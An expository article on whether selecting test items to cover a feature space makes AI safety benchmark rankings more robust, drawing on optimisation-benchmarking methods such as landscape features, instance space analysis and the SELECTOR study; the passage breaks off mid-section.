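# Coverage-based selection of test items and the robustness of AI safety rankings

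## What it means for a safety ranking to be robust

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring how an AI model responds to them. Developers and outside evaluators run models on these benchmarks and publish rankings by average score, which people who can't test the models themselves rely on. But a ranking depends on which prompts are in the set. Researchers who benchmark optimisation algorithms (programs that search for the best solution to a mathematical problem) had the same problem, because different test suites ranked different algorithms first. Some of them chose test problems spread evenly over a space of measured features, and their results became more consistent. This method may not carry over to AI safety, where the test items are mostly text and someone has to decide what counts as a good answer.

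### Items, suites and scores

An item is a single test prompt or task for an AI model, or a single problem instance for an optimisation algorithm. A suite is a published collection of items together with its scoring rule. A judge, which can be a simple program or another language model, classifies each response as safe or unsafe, and the model's score is usually the percentage of items it passes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use such pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure.

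The most familiar suites consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse. HarmBench has 400 of them, on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm, according to AIMS's *HarmBench*, a catalogue entry from a Stanford lab. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories based on government regulations and company policies.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on such a suite but be useless. Over-refusal suites test for this problem. AIMS's *XSTest* describes a suite of 450 items that pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe prompts that resemble them. OR-Bench has a benign set and a toxic set. According to AIMS's *OR-Bench*, a model earns a point for each benign prompt it does not refuse and each toxic prompt it refuses.

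Truthfulness suites include MASK, which tests whether pressure can make a model state something it does not believe, and a test that compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on hard academic questions. In agent tasks, the model acts over many steps, for instance in a text-based adventure game, and is scored on how often it deceives or does harm.

Index-makers then combine test suites. The AI Dashboard in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* ranks models by their average on six tests of refusal, honesty and agent behaviour, scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores being safer. Stanford's HELM Safety averages five tests, including HarmBench and XSTest, so its single score counts both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Scale Labs separates the two on its FORTRESS leaderboard, which ranks models by how much harmful content they produce and lists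 their over-refusal scores alongside. The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) receives results from four such collections as evidence for grading AI companies, although the four do not all rank the same model first.

Versions of a test suite that share a name can also run differently. The original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to its requests, while the HELM version puts each request to the model directly and uses a different classifier as judge. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that the same responses can receive different safety estimates under different scoring rules, so the choice of judge can by itself affect the result.

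### Repeated items as hidden weights

A plain average gives every item the same weight, so if eight out of ten items test nearly the same thing, that thing makes up 80% of the score, even if nobody intended it to.

Take a suite with eight near-identical prompts asking for help with fraud and two prompts asking for somebody's private data. Model A responds safely to all the fraud prompts and to neither privacy prompt. Model B responds safely to five of the fraud prompts and to both privacy prompts. Now throw out seven of the fraud prompts as redundant:

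| Items counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All ten prompts | 80% | 70% |
| One fraud prompt, both privacy prompts | 33% | 67% or 100% |

Model B's second score depends on whether it handled the remaining fraud prompt safely. The ranking reverses either way, even though neither model has changed.

Let *w* be the share of the total weight that falls on fraud. A scores *w*. B scores 5/8 of *w* on fraud plus the remaining 1 − *w* on privacy, for a total of 1 − 3*w*/8. A therefore leads only if *w* is more than 8/11, about 73%, and the ranking flips below that. Fraud's share is 80% in the original suite, just above the threshold, and 33% in the trimmed one, far below it. Anyone who reports that A is safer is making a judgment, probably without noticing, about how much fraud matters relative to privacy.

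Similar items accumulate in safety datasets when dataset makers use templates or borrow from older datasets. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 26 use hand-written templates filled in with different terms. One of these, HolisticBias, combines 26 sentence templates with around 600 descriptions of people to produce about 459,800 test cases. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones. Even a small dataset can be repetitive. AdvBench contains only 520 harmful requests, and *Intent Laundering* (2026) classifies more than 45% of them as near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95.

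*Intent Laundering* treats each group of duplicates as a single malicious intent, so one refusal or one harmful answer is enough to settle how the model handles it. This is a natural and decent argument for deleting copies, but deleting them can hide inconsistent behavior. Model B refused five fraud prompts and complied with three that were almost the same. An evaluator can see from all eight prompts that B is unreliable on fraud, but would think B always refuses or always complies if only one prompt were kept.

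The original weights may also have been right. If real users ask for help with fraud four times as often as they ask for private data, an eight-to-two split accurately reflects use. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a set of optimisation problems be both diverse, to expose the strengths and weaknesses of different algorithms, and representative of the problems about which people will draw conclusions. These two aims can conflict, because a representative set repeats common types of problem.

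Yu and colleagues suggest accounting for frequency explicitly by multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real use. In the chatbot conversations they draw on, sexual content makes up about 6% of queries and self-harm about 0.05%. On frequency alone, sexual content would weigh more than a hundred times as much as self-harm. Few people would accept that weighting without some allowance for severity, which Yu and colleagues also want to include in the calculation.

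In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed using a formula, rather than human judgment, to set the weights when averaging results. Their example has three players related as in rock, paper, scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three average zero. Entering scissors twice gives rock an extra win and paper an extra loss, which moves rock's average to +1.15 and paper's to −1.15, although no player's skill has changed. Their method, Nash averaging, computes weights from the results themselves so that copies share one weight, and rock no longer comes out ahead. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with the weights.

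In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) have the designer of a benchmark choose a measure of distance between tasks, and a weighting function then makes close neighbours share weight. The weights can depend heavily on that choice. For example, two of the six tests on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard take place in text-based games, and together they make up a third of the index. They are close neighbours if distance is measured by setting, but they may be no closer than any other pair if it is measured by behaviour, since one tests for deception and the other for wanton harm. Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out that equal weights also carry an assumption about how the tasks relate to one another, for example that all of them are equally different. Removing redundancy therefore needs justification, just as leaving it in does.

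### Four senses of robustness

People who call a ranking robust may mean any of four things, and the fraud example is enough to pull them apart.

Repeatability means that rerunning the same selection method gives the same ranking. Suppose the method keeps both privacy prompts and one randomly chosen fraud prompt. B ranks first whichever fraud prompt is chosen, so the ranking is perfectly repeatable. Fidelity means that the selected prompts give the same ranking as the full suite. This method lacks fidelity because the full suite ranks A first.

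Halving the suite in proportion instead would keep four fraud prompts, chosen at random, and one privacy prompt. On average the scores stay at 80% and 70%, as in the full suite. But of the 70 ways to pick four fraud prompts out of eight, only 35 leave A ahead, while 30 produce a tie and five put B ahead. The method is therefore faithful on average but not repeatable. Fidelity also doesn't correct the eight-to-two split between fraud and privacy prompts, because the smaller set keeps the same proportions.

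Agreement across suites means that different suites, or subsets drawn from them, rank the models similarly. This is often stronger evidence, but a second suite that reused the first suite's fraud prompts would agree with it without adding evidence. Disagreement is also ambiguous. A suite of harmful requests and a suite of harmless requests that sound dangerous may each measure what it is meant to measure and still rank the models in opposite orders, because a cautious model does well on the first and badly on the second.

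Validity means that the ranking reflects the property it is supposed to measure. This is the hardest of the four to check, since nobody has a list of the models' true safety to compare with. Yu and colleagues give the example that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does. A ranking can have the other three kinds of robustness without being valid. If every suite used a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, the judge's verdicts would always be consistent, subsets would match their parent suites, and the suites' rankings might well agree. Yet a model that apologised and then gave the dangerous instructions could come first.

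Even so, instability limits how valid a ranking can be. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) excludes benchmarks with unreliable model rankings before comparing the rest, on the grounds that an unreliable ranking is uninformative. A handful of prompts drawn at random from real use would test the right thing, but the resulting ranking could change with every draw.

### Putting a number on agreement

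Suppose three suites rank four models, C, D, E and F, with 1 for the safest:

| Model | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Suite 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Spearman's rho compares two rankings. Its formula uses *T*, the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. With *n* models and no ties, rho is 1 − 6*T*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). It equals 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed orders. Only C and D change rank between suites 1 and 2, by one place each, so *T* is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

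Suites 1 and 3 also have a rho of 0.8, because E and F trade places. Yet suites 1 and 3 rank the same model as safest, while suites 1 and 2 do not. Rho counts a swap at the top the same as a swap at the bottom, which is unhelpful if the ranking is meant to identify the safest model. A high rho is also easy to get by chance when there are few models. Four models have 24 possible orders, and four of those have a rho of 0.8 or more with any given order, so a random order reaches 0.8 one time in six.

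Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. It is calculated by adding up the ranks each system receives across the suites. If the three suites agreed completely, the sums would be 3, 6, 9 and 12, the widest possible spread. If the suites disagreed strongly, the sums would all be close to their mean of 7.5. W is the sum of squared distances from that mean, divided by the largest value it could take. Here the squares add up to 37 and the maximum is 45, so W is about 0.82. Neither statistic measures validity, since three suites that miss the same safety problem can still reach a W of 1.

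### Choosing items by features or by responses

The question is whether choosing safety items for their spread would make rankings more robust, and in which of the four senses. Coverage-based selection means choosing items so that they spread over a space of item features, without looking at how the ranked systems perform. Response-based selection means choosing items by how earlier systems performed on them, for instance by keeping the ones that separated those systems most sharply. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues make much the same distinction in optimisation, between judging a set of problems in feature space and judging it in performance space. Response-based selection cannot detect differences between items that did not affect how the earlier systems performed, a limitation that Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge in Nash averaging. Coverage-based selection can detect such differences,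 but it may also spread items along a feature, such as the length or wording of a prompt, that has no bearing on whether a model behaves safely.

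## How optimisation problems are described by measured features

To spread test problems evenly, researchers need a way to measure how different two problems are. In continuous optimisation, the goal is to find the input numbers that make a function as small as possible. For example, an engineer might look for the thicknesses of ten car parts that do best in a simulated crash. The algorithm has access only to the simulation's scores, so it tries a set of thicknesses and uses the scores so far to choose the next set.

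A problem instance is one fully specified version of an optimisation problem. Many researchers use the BBOB (Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking) suite. It has 24 functions, each with many instances made by shifting, rotating or rescaling the function. The simplest function, the sphere, is a smooth bowl, and its instances differ in where the bottom of the bowl lies.

### From a function to a list of numbers

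Exploratory landscape analysis describes a function by statistics computed from a sample of its values. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (Kerschke and Trautmann, 2017) reports that Olaf Mersmann and colleagues introduced it in 2011 with 50 measures in six classes. The list has since grown, and *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (Cenikj, Nikolikj and colleagues, 2024) counts 343 features in one popular software package. Computing most of them involves scattering points across the range of allowed inputs, evaluating the function at each point, and calculating the features from the points and their values. This does not require running the algorithms under comparison.

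Dispersion features measure how close together the best sample points lie. Lunacek and Whitley proposed them in 2006, according to *Landscape Analysis for Surrogate Models in the Evolutionary Black-Box Context* (2022). The average distance between the best points is divided by the average for the whole sample, so the ratio is low when the best points are clustered and high when they are scattered. For example, suppose a sample has eight points one unit apart, from −3.5 to 3.5, with an average distance of 3. When minimising *x*², the best half of the sample is the four middle points, which are 1.67 apart on average, giving a ratio of 0.56. When minimising a function with two valleys, the smaller of (*x* − 3)² and (*x* + 3)², the best four points form one pair at each end, with an average distance of 4.33 and a ratio of 1.44.

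Meta-model features measure how well a simple formula fits the sample. A quadratic curve explains all the variation in *x*² but only 64% of the variation in the two-valley function. (The standard feature also corrects for the number of terms in the formula.) Here are both kinds of feature for three functions on the same eight points:

| Function | Dispersion ratio | Straight line explains | Quadratic explains |
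|---|---|---|---|
| One valley, at 0 | 0.56 | 0% | 100% |
| One valley, at 3 | 0.56 | 90% | 100% |
| Two valleys, at −3 and 3 | 1.44 | 0% | 64% |

To compute level-set features, researchers split the sample at a threshold into good and bad points, train simple classifiers to tell the two apart by location, and use the classifiers' error rates as the features. A function with several valleys tends to have several separate patches of good points, and the simpler classifiers make mistakes on those.

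Each instance is represented by a list of numbers, or a point in feature space, and the distance between two points measures how much the instances differ. This distance also has hidden weights, because some sets of features are larger than others. The dispersion set has 16 features because it repeats the comparison at several cut-offs, such as the best 10% and the best 25%, as *Exploratory Landscape Analysis for Mixed-Variable Problems* (2024) describes. The set for the distribution of function values has only three, according to *Hybridizing Target- and SHAP-encoded Features for Algorithm Selection in Mixed-variable Black-box Optimization* (2024). If all the features are on the same scale and the distance is unweighted, dispersion contributes more than five times as many terms as the distribution of values, whether or not it is more important.

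### Instance space analysis

In 1976 J. Rice framed the choice of algorithm as a prediction problem. The task is to learn a rule that uses a new problem's features to pick the best algorithm for it, given a set of problems with known features, a set of algorithms and a measure of performance. Instance space analysis (ISA), which Kate Smith-Miles and her co-workers in Melbourne have developed since 2007, adds a two-dimensional map of the problems that shows where each algorithm does well. Smith-Miles, Muñoz and Neelofar (2020) offer the software on a website, MATILDA, with maps for problems from graph colouring to time-series forecasting. Other researchers have applied the method to tests of autonomous vehicles.

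*Instance Space Analysis for Algorithm Testing*, by Smith-Miles and Muñoz, compares two strong algorithms for university timetabling on 8,199 instances. One is based on simulated annealing and the other on tabu search. By the usual count, they performed about equally well. Annealing was best on 26% of instances, tabu search was best on 29%, and they tied on the rest.

ISA starts from a table of each instance's features and each algorithm's performance on that instance. The researcher also has to define good performance, either as a fixed standard or as coming within some margin of the best algorithm. Smith-Miles and Muñoz admit that this definition is somewhat arbitrary and strongly affects the results. In the timetabling example, good performance on an instance meant producing a timetable with no more conflicts than the other algorithm's.

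Next, the software discards features that don't help explain performance. For each algorithm, it keeps the feature that correlates most strongly with performance, plus any other with a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative. It then groups features that largely duplicate each other and takes one from each group, choosing the combination that best predicts where each algorithm does well. This cut the timetabling features from 32 to seven, including the number of courses and the number of spare seats.

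The map comes from those features. Let *F* be the table of selected features and *Y* the table of performance results. The software gives each instance two coordinates, *Z* = *AF*, and looks for the matrices *A*, *B* and *C* that minimise

‖*F* − *BZ*‖² + ‖*Y* − *CZ*‖².

The first term is the error in reconstructing the features from the map, and the second is the error in reconstructing performance. In a good solution, features and performance both rise or fall steadily across the map, so readers can see in which direction the problems get harder. The software also estimates an outer boundary from the highest and lowest value of each feature, excluding combinations that are unlikely given the correlations between features.

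An algorithm's footprint is the region of the map where the evidence suggests it will do well. The software finds dense clusters of instances on which the algorithm did well and draws an outline around them. Each footprint has an area, a density (instances per unit of area) and a purity, which is the share of instances inside it on which the algorithm did well. Where two algorithms both appear to be best, the software gives the overlap to the one with higher purity there.

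For timetabling, annealing was best over 36.5% of the map and tabu search over 29.6%. In the remaining third, there were too few instances or the results were too mixed to name a winner. Annealing was best when the rooms had more than 400 spare seats, and tabu search when they had between 200 and 400. The two algorithms therefore did well on different instances, although their average performance was similar. A selector that chose by position on the map picked a best algorithm 87.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for always using tabu search. But the map is least helpful for the instances closest to actual use, the 21 real timetables from the University of Udine, which lie in a region where neither algorithm was consistently better.

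The last step is to look for empty areas inside the boundary. To fill them, researchers can change the settings of an instance generator, or use a genetic algorithm to evolve existing instances towards a target point on the map. They then repeat the analysis, which may change the selected features and the axes. In graph colouring, according to MATILDA, newly evolved graphs challenged conclusions that researchers had drawn from existing generators alone. Christiansen and Smith-Miles (2025) say they did their study, *Instance Space Analysis for the Quadratic Assignment Problem*, because unrepresentative test instances can mislead people about an algorithm's strengths.

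ISA differs from coverage-based selection mainly in using performance data, first to choose its features and then to place instances on the map. SELECTOR, a coverage-based method, picks diverse problems from their landscape features alone. In the timetabling example, ISA could drop 25 features as irrelevant or redundant, whereas a coverage method would have to spread instances along all 32 or find some other reason to leave some out. But the features ISA keeps depend on the algorithms in its performance data. If a feature matters only to an algorithm that nobody has tested yet, ISA will probably drop it, and the map will then show no gap where that algorithm would fail. Ranking algorithms on instances chosen with the help of their own results is also somewhat circular.

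### Thinning out maximum-flow problems

Generating instances to fill gaps can leave other parts of the map overcrowded. Alipour, Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2022) encountered this in *Enhanced instance space analysis for the maximum flow problem*. The problem is to find how much of a commodity can flow through a network from a source to a destination. They collected 8,508 instances from 16 generators and a set of real computer-vision problems, and compared the speed of four algorithms. An algorithm did well on an instance if its time was within 5% of the fastest. The first map had large empty areas, so they generated more instances, bringing the total to 25,401. These filled many of the gaps but created dense pockets of near-identical networks.

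Such pockets distort every later step of ISA by changing the correlations used to select features, the shape of the projection, and the training of the classifiers that predict performance. Alipour and colleagues therefore removed one of two instances if the distance between their feature lists was no more than a threshold θ and every algorithm had the same good-or-bad result on both. If two instances were this close but some algorithm did well on one and badly on the other, both could stay, because the difference is information that the features failed to capture.

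The second condition addresses the earlier objection to deleting near-identical fraud prompts. The rule would keep two of the eight, one that Model B handled safely and one that it did not. The evaluator would still see that B is inconsistent but not how often it fails, since three failures in eight would become one in two. The rule isn't purely coverage-based, because it needs the models' results.

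Raising θ spreads the instances more evenly but removes more of them. In the extreme case, a single remaining instance would count as perfectly uniform. ISA needs some density because a footprint supported by only a few instances is weak evidence. Alipour and colleagues measured evenness by the distance from each instance to its nearest neighbour. Their score is 1 minus the ratio of the standard deviation of those distances to their mean, so it equals 1 when all the distances are equal. They judged a score of at least 0.5 acceptable and chose the smallest θ that achieved it, which keeps as many instances as that threshold allows.

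Alipour and colleagues applied the rule twice, because the choice of features depends on the instances and the distances between instances depend on the features. After the first pass, which used all 14 features and θ at 0.20, ISA selected six features. They then returned to the full collection and thinned it using only those six, with θ at 0.15. In the final set, 37% of instances had a close neighbour on which at least one algorithm performed differently. They take this high share as a sign that the six features are still incomplete.

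On the thinned set, a pseudoflow algorithm did well on 75% of instances, while the three push-relabel algorithms did well on between 8% and 24%. The push-relabel algorithms were preferable on some sparse networks, such as those with similar connections and capacities throughout. The map's predictions of success were right 89% of the time for the pseudoflow algorithm, but less than half the time for the other three.

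The pseudoflow algorithm had also led over most of the first map, before any thinning, so evening out the instances did not change the overall winner. Thinning also could not correct a bias in the whole collection. Alipour and colleagues point out that the generators are older than the pseudoflow algorithms, and that their designers meant them to be hard for earlier families of algorithms. The whole collection may therefore have been easy for the pseudoflow algorithm, and testing on a subset of it would not reveal this.

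### How reliable the features are

Coverage helps only if problems that are far apart in feature space also tend to affect algorithms differently. The features of a given problem should at least be stable, but they often aren't. Renau, Doerr and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploratory Landscape Analysis is Strongly Sensitive to the Sampling Strategy* that feature values depend heavily on how researchers choose the sample points. *Sampling on Random Subspaces under Limited Data* (2026) notes that with few points or many dimensions, two independent samples of one function can give quite different features. There is no agreed remedy. According to Cenikj and colleagues, some studies compute the features once and others average up to 100 repetitions.

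Shifting a function can also change its features. In the table above, moving the valley from 0 to 3 does not change dispersion or the quadratic fit, but it raises the straight-line fit from 0% to 90%, because most of the sample now lies on one side of the valley. Long, Vermetten and colleagues (2022), in *BBOB Instance Analysis*, tested this on 500 instances of each of the 24 BBOB functions. They drew 100 samples of 1,000 points for each instance and computed 65 features. For each feature, they compared all 124,750 pairs of instances of the same function. Many features differed significantly between instances, even for the sphere. In five dimensions, only four functions showed no differences, although the differences were smaller in twenty dimensions.

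This is less damaging than it sounds, because a statistically significant difference can be small, and on a two-dimensional plot most instances of a function still clustered tightly together. Some of the differences may also affect how algorithms perform. Long and colleagues ran eight algorithms 50 times on every five-dimensional instance, a total of 4.8 million runs, and only random search performed nearly the same on all instances of a function. They suggest the limits on the search range are partly responsible, since moving the valley changes its distance from the edges and from an algorithm's starting points. They had not yet clearly linked the changes in features to the changes in performance, so it is uncertain how much of the variation in features is useful.

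Which optimisation problems look alike can depend on how they are described. Gjorgjieva, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *On the Structural (Dis)agreement of Landscape Representations in Black-Box Optimization*, blended 552 ordered pairs of BBOB functions into 8,280 new instances. They described each instance in four ways, once by 62 landscape features and once by the outputs of each of three neural networks, DeepELA, DoE2Vec and TransOptAS. For each type of description, they tried five clustering methods with between 5 and 500 clusters and kept the grouping with the best silhouette score, which is high when clusters are compact and well separated.

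| Description | Clusters | Silhouette | Homogeneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape features | 6 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| DeepELA | 12 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| DoE2Vec | 355 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| TransOptAS | 5 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains instances of only one pair of functions, and completeness is 1 if all instances of a pair land in the same cluster. The homogeneity scores are not directly comparable, because five clusters cannot separate 552 pairs however good the description is. Five clusters can score at most about 0.25, and 355 clusters about 0.93. But the descriptions also differ greatly in how many clusters they produce. A test suite with one problem from each cluster would have five problems using one description and 355 using another.

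Gjorgjieva and colleagues also checked whether instances in the same cluster had the same best algorithm. They compared five variants of differential evolution and, separately, five variants of particle swarm optimisation. The match was weak for all four descriptions, with homogeneity between 0.03 and 0.30 and completeness never above 0.07. This may be partly because variants of a single algorithm often perform so similarly that the winner is nearly arbitrary. But Nikolikj, Doerr and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Instance Footprint*, had trouble even predicting how well one variant of differential evolution would do. Their model used 30 landscape features and was trained on other instances of the same functions. On five of the 24 functions, including the sphere, the algorithm reached its target every time, yet the model's estimate of how close it would get was always off by more than 15%.

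Other predictions from features have gone much better. Sharman (2025) used ISA on the maximum clique problem, which is to find the largest group of nodes in a network that all link to each other, and picked the best algorithm on 88% of 34 hard test instances. However, Sharman's features describe networks, and ISA had selected them for their link to performance. For the continuous problems that landscape features describe, Gjorgjieva and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of feature-based selectors on kinds of problem they had not trained on. None did better than always using the algorithm with the best overall record.

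## Selecting diverse optimisation problems and what it did to algorithm rankings

Choosing a diverse set of test problems demands less of landscape features than predicting the best algorithm for an unfamiliar problem, because the features only have to show which problems are alike. In *SELECTOR*, Cenikj, Lang and colleagues (2022) used the features to choose dissimilar problems from a large pool, compared algorithms on those problems, and repeated the choice up to 30 times to see whether the result changed.

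### Five suites, three verdicts

The pool had 222 problems, each with ten input variables. BBOB supplied 120, five instances of each of its 24 functions. The other 102 came from four competitions at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC). Cenikj and colleagues ran three algorithms 30 times on every problem, for a total of almost 20,000 runs. Each algorithm repeatedly improves a group of candidate solutions. CMA-ES draws new candidates from a probability distribution that it adapts during the run. Differential evolution (DE) recombines existing candidates, and the particle swarm method RSPSO moves candidates towards the best ones found so far.

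They ranked the algorithms from 1 to 3 on each problem, using the full spread of the 30 results so that a few bad runs would not distort the comparison. A Friedman test then showed whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain, and a Nemenyi test showed which pairs of algorithms differed. The verdicts depended on the suite:

| Suite | Problems | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| BBOB | 120 | RSPSO beats both others |
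| CEC 2013 | 28 | No significant differences |
| CEC 2014 | 30 | No significant differences |
| CEC 2015 | 15 | DE beats both others |
| CEC 2017 | 29 | RSPSO beats both others |
| All five together | 222 | RSPSO beats both others |

As Cenikj and colleagues point out, a researcher could make DE look best by reporting only the results on CEC 2015, or RSPSO by reporting only those on BBOB.

Some of this conflict may come from the sizes of the suites. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) gives the gap in average rank that two algorithms need to differ significantly under the Nemenyi test. For three algorithms and *N* problems, at the usual 5% level, the gap is 2.343 × √(2/*N*), which is 0.30 for BBOB and 0.63 for CEC 2013. If RSPSO led by 0.4 of a rank on both suites, it would win on BBOB but tie on CEC 2013. Suite size can't explain the CEC 2015 result,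 though, because DE came out ahead of both rivals even though that suite has only 15 problems and so requires a gap of 0.86.

### One problem from each cluster

Cenikj and colleagues described each problem by 63 landscape features, taking the median of 30 calculations for each feature. They measured the similarity of two problems by the cosine of the angle between their feature lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

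Their clustering method starts with each problem in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. It produced 12 clusters, six with a single problem and one with 190. They therefore split the largest cluster into ten, making 21 in total, and took the problem nearest the centre of each.

Selecting one problem per cluster gives rare types of problem more weight than they had in the pool. The 11 clusters that stayed intact hold only 32 problems, or 14% of the pool, but they supply 11 of the 21 selected problems, just over half. A problem alone in its cluster counts for 1/21 of the result instead of 1/222, more than ten times as much. The weight of the large cluster depends on how finely the researcher divides it. Its 190 problems would have 8% of the weight as one cluster, but they have 48% as ten clusters and 58% as fifteen.

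Cenikj and colleagues tried both ten and fifteen, and each time only CMA-ES and RSPSO differed significantly, with a p-value of 0.02. They then drew representatives at random from the 12.5% or 25% of problems nearest the centre of each larger cluster, instead of always using the most central problem. In 15 draws at each setting, they found a difference between CMA-ES and RSPSO every time, between CMA-ES and DE once, and between DE and RSPSO never.

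### Dominating and independent sets

The other two selection methods use a graph in which each node is a problem and a link joins two problems if their similarity is above a threshold. In a dominating set, every problem left out is linked to at least one problem in the set. An independent set contains no linked pair, and it is maximal if adding any other problem would include a linked pair.

Take six problems, A to F. A has links to B, C and D. D also has a link to E, and F has no links at all. Here is how some possible selections fare:

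| Selection | Dominating? | Maximal independent? |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, F | Yes | No, A and D are similar |
| A, E, F | Yes | Yes |
| B, C, D, F | Yes | Yes |
| B, C, E, F | Yes | Yes |
| B, F | No, nothing stands in for C, D or E | No, C, D or E could join |

The three selections with "yes" in both columns are the only maximal independent sets in this graph. They differ in size because an independent set is maximal when no other problem can be added to it, even if a larger independent set exists. F appears in all three because no other problem can substitute for it. Every maximal independent set is also dominating, because any problem with no link to the set could have been added. The reverse isn't true, as A, D, F shows, so in principle a researcher could use the two rules as separate checks on each other.

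In practice, selecting by dominating sets and selecting by maximal independent sets were probably the same check. Cenikj and colleagues used the Python library NetworkX, whose dominating-set routine picks a problem, crosses out everything similar to it, and picks again from what remains. Starting from A, it crosses out B, C and D and then takes E and F. It can never return A, D, F, because it never picks a problem it has crossed out. Every dominating set it returns is therefore also a maximal independent set. The documentation for an older release of NetworkX refers to the same underlying algorithm.

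### Thirty reselections

Both graph routines can return different sets depending on where they start, so Cenikj and colleagues ran each one 30 times at each threshold. At 0.5 and 0.7 the routines picked at most eight problems, too few for the Friedman test. The results for the higher thresholds, as the number of reselections out of 30 that gave each verdict, were:

| Threshold and rule | Problems selected | CMA-ES and RSPSO differ | No difference, CMA-ES and DE | No difference, DE and RSPSO |
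|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, dominating | 11–12 | 25 | 27 | 30 |
| 0.90, independent | 11–13 | 27 | 27 | 30 |
| 0.95, dominating | 16–18 | 27 | 26 | 30 |
| 0.95, independent | 16–19 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.97, dominating | 20–24 | 30 | 22 | 30 |
| 0.97, independent | 21–24 | 30 | 24 | 30 |

The most common result is the same in every row and matches the result from clustering. Cenikj and colleagues then repeated the experiment with four more portfolios, each of three arbitrarily chosen algorithms. The separate suites gave conflicting results for at least three of the four portfolios. They report that the selected subsets gave consistent results for all four. Their summary of this check uses a threshold of 0.90 for the graph methods, the setting that produces the smallest subsets.

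### Why small subsets tend to agree

Small subsets make it hard to detect differences between algorithms. The Nemenyi test requires a gap in average rank of 0.22 on all 222 problems, 0.68 on 24 problems and 1.00 on 11. Ranks only run from 1 to 3, so a gap of 1.00 is half the largest possible. If RSPSO led DE by 0.4 of a rank on average, the test would find a clear difference on all 222 problems but would nearly always find none on subsets of 11.

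This may well explain the 30 out of 30 for DE and RSPSO, since RSPSO did beat DE on the whole pool. Demšar warns that when a test detects no difference, the correct conclusion is that the data are insufficient, not that the algorithms are equal. The results for CMA-ES and DE also fit this explanation, because agreement on "no difference" was lowest at the 0.97 threshold, where the subsets were largest and a real difference was most likely to be detected.

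The result for CMA-ES and RSPSO is more impressive. With only 11 problems, a difference has to be at least a full rank to be significant, and 25 or more of the 30 reselections produced a gap that large. Low statistical power doesn't explain this result, because it would have made a significant difference harder to find.

But the reselections also shared many of their problems, which would tend to make their results agree. At the 0.90 threshold, six problems had no links, so every reselection included all six. Another three were similar only to one another, so every reselection included exactly one of them. These nine problems, all from BBOB, therefore fill seven places in every subset, and a separate group of 11 similar problems takes at least one more. In a subset of 11, that leaves at most three places for the largest connected group, which contains 201 problems, about 90% of the pool.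 Two random subsets of 11 from the same pool would share only about half a problem on average.

Whether those few problems deserve so much weight depends on the similarity measure. About 78% of all pairs in the pool have a similarity above 0.90, and 85% have a similarity above 0.50. By this measure, most of the pool looks nearly identical apart from a few outliers. The suites may be that repetitive, or a few features with large values may dominate the angle and hide other differences. Cenikj and colleagues leave other similarity measures and feature transformations for future work.

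They compared their subsets with the separate suites and with the whole pool, but not with random subsets of the same size. That comparison would show how much of the consistency comes from choosing diverse problems and how much from using few of them. If random subsets of 11 also never showed a difference between DE and RSPSO, coverage would not explain that result. If they showed a difference between CMA-ES and RSPSO much less often than the selected subsets did, that would be good evidence that choosing diverse problems made the difference easier to detect.

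The experiments show repeatability, at least for verdicts on whether two algorithms differ. The counts don't record which one was ahead. The experiments don't show fidelity, because the whole pool separates RSPSO from DE and the selected subsets do not. Cenikj and colleagues wanted more even coverage than the pool offered, so the different verdict could be a correction. But they had no set of real engineering problems to check which verdict is right, so validity is untested.

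Testing whether rankings agree across suites would also need a different experiment, because every reselection came from the same pool. One could apply the method separately to the BBOB and CEC problems and see whether the two selections rank the algorithms similarly.

### When a diverse set is the wrong set

In *Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models*, Dietrich, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) compared diverse and random sets of problems for training algorithm selectors, which are models that predict from a problem's features which algorithm to run. Their evidence about rankings is therefore indirect, but they asked a question close to the one about benchmarks, which is whether a diverse sample of problems supports better conclusions than a random one.

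They used a generator called MA-BBOB, which blends BBOB functions, to make 11,800 new functions in two dimensions and another 11,800 in five. They built the diverse training sets by repeatedly adding the function whose 29 features differed most from those of the functions already chosen. They did not use SELECTOR's graph method, partly because it scales poorly to so many problems. For comparison, they trained some selectors on random samples and others on the original BBOB functions.

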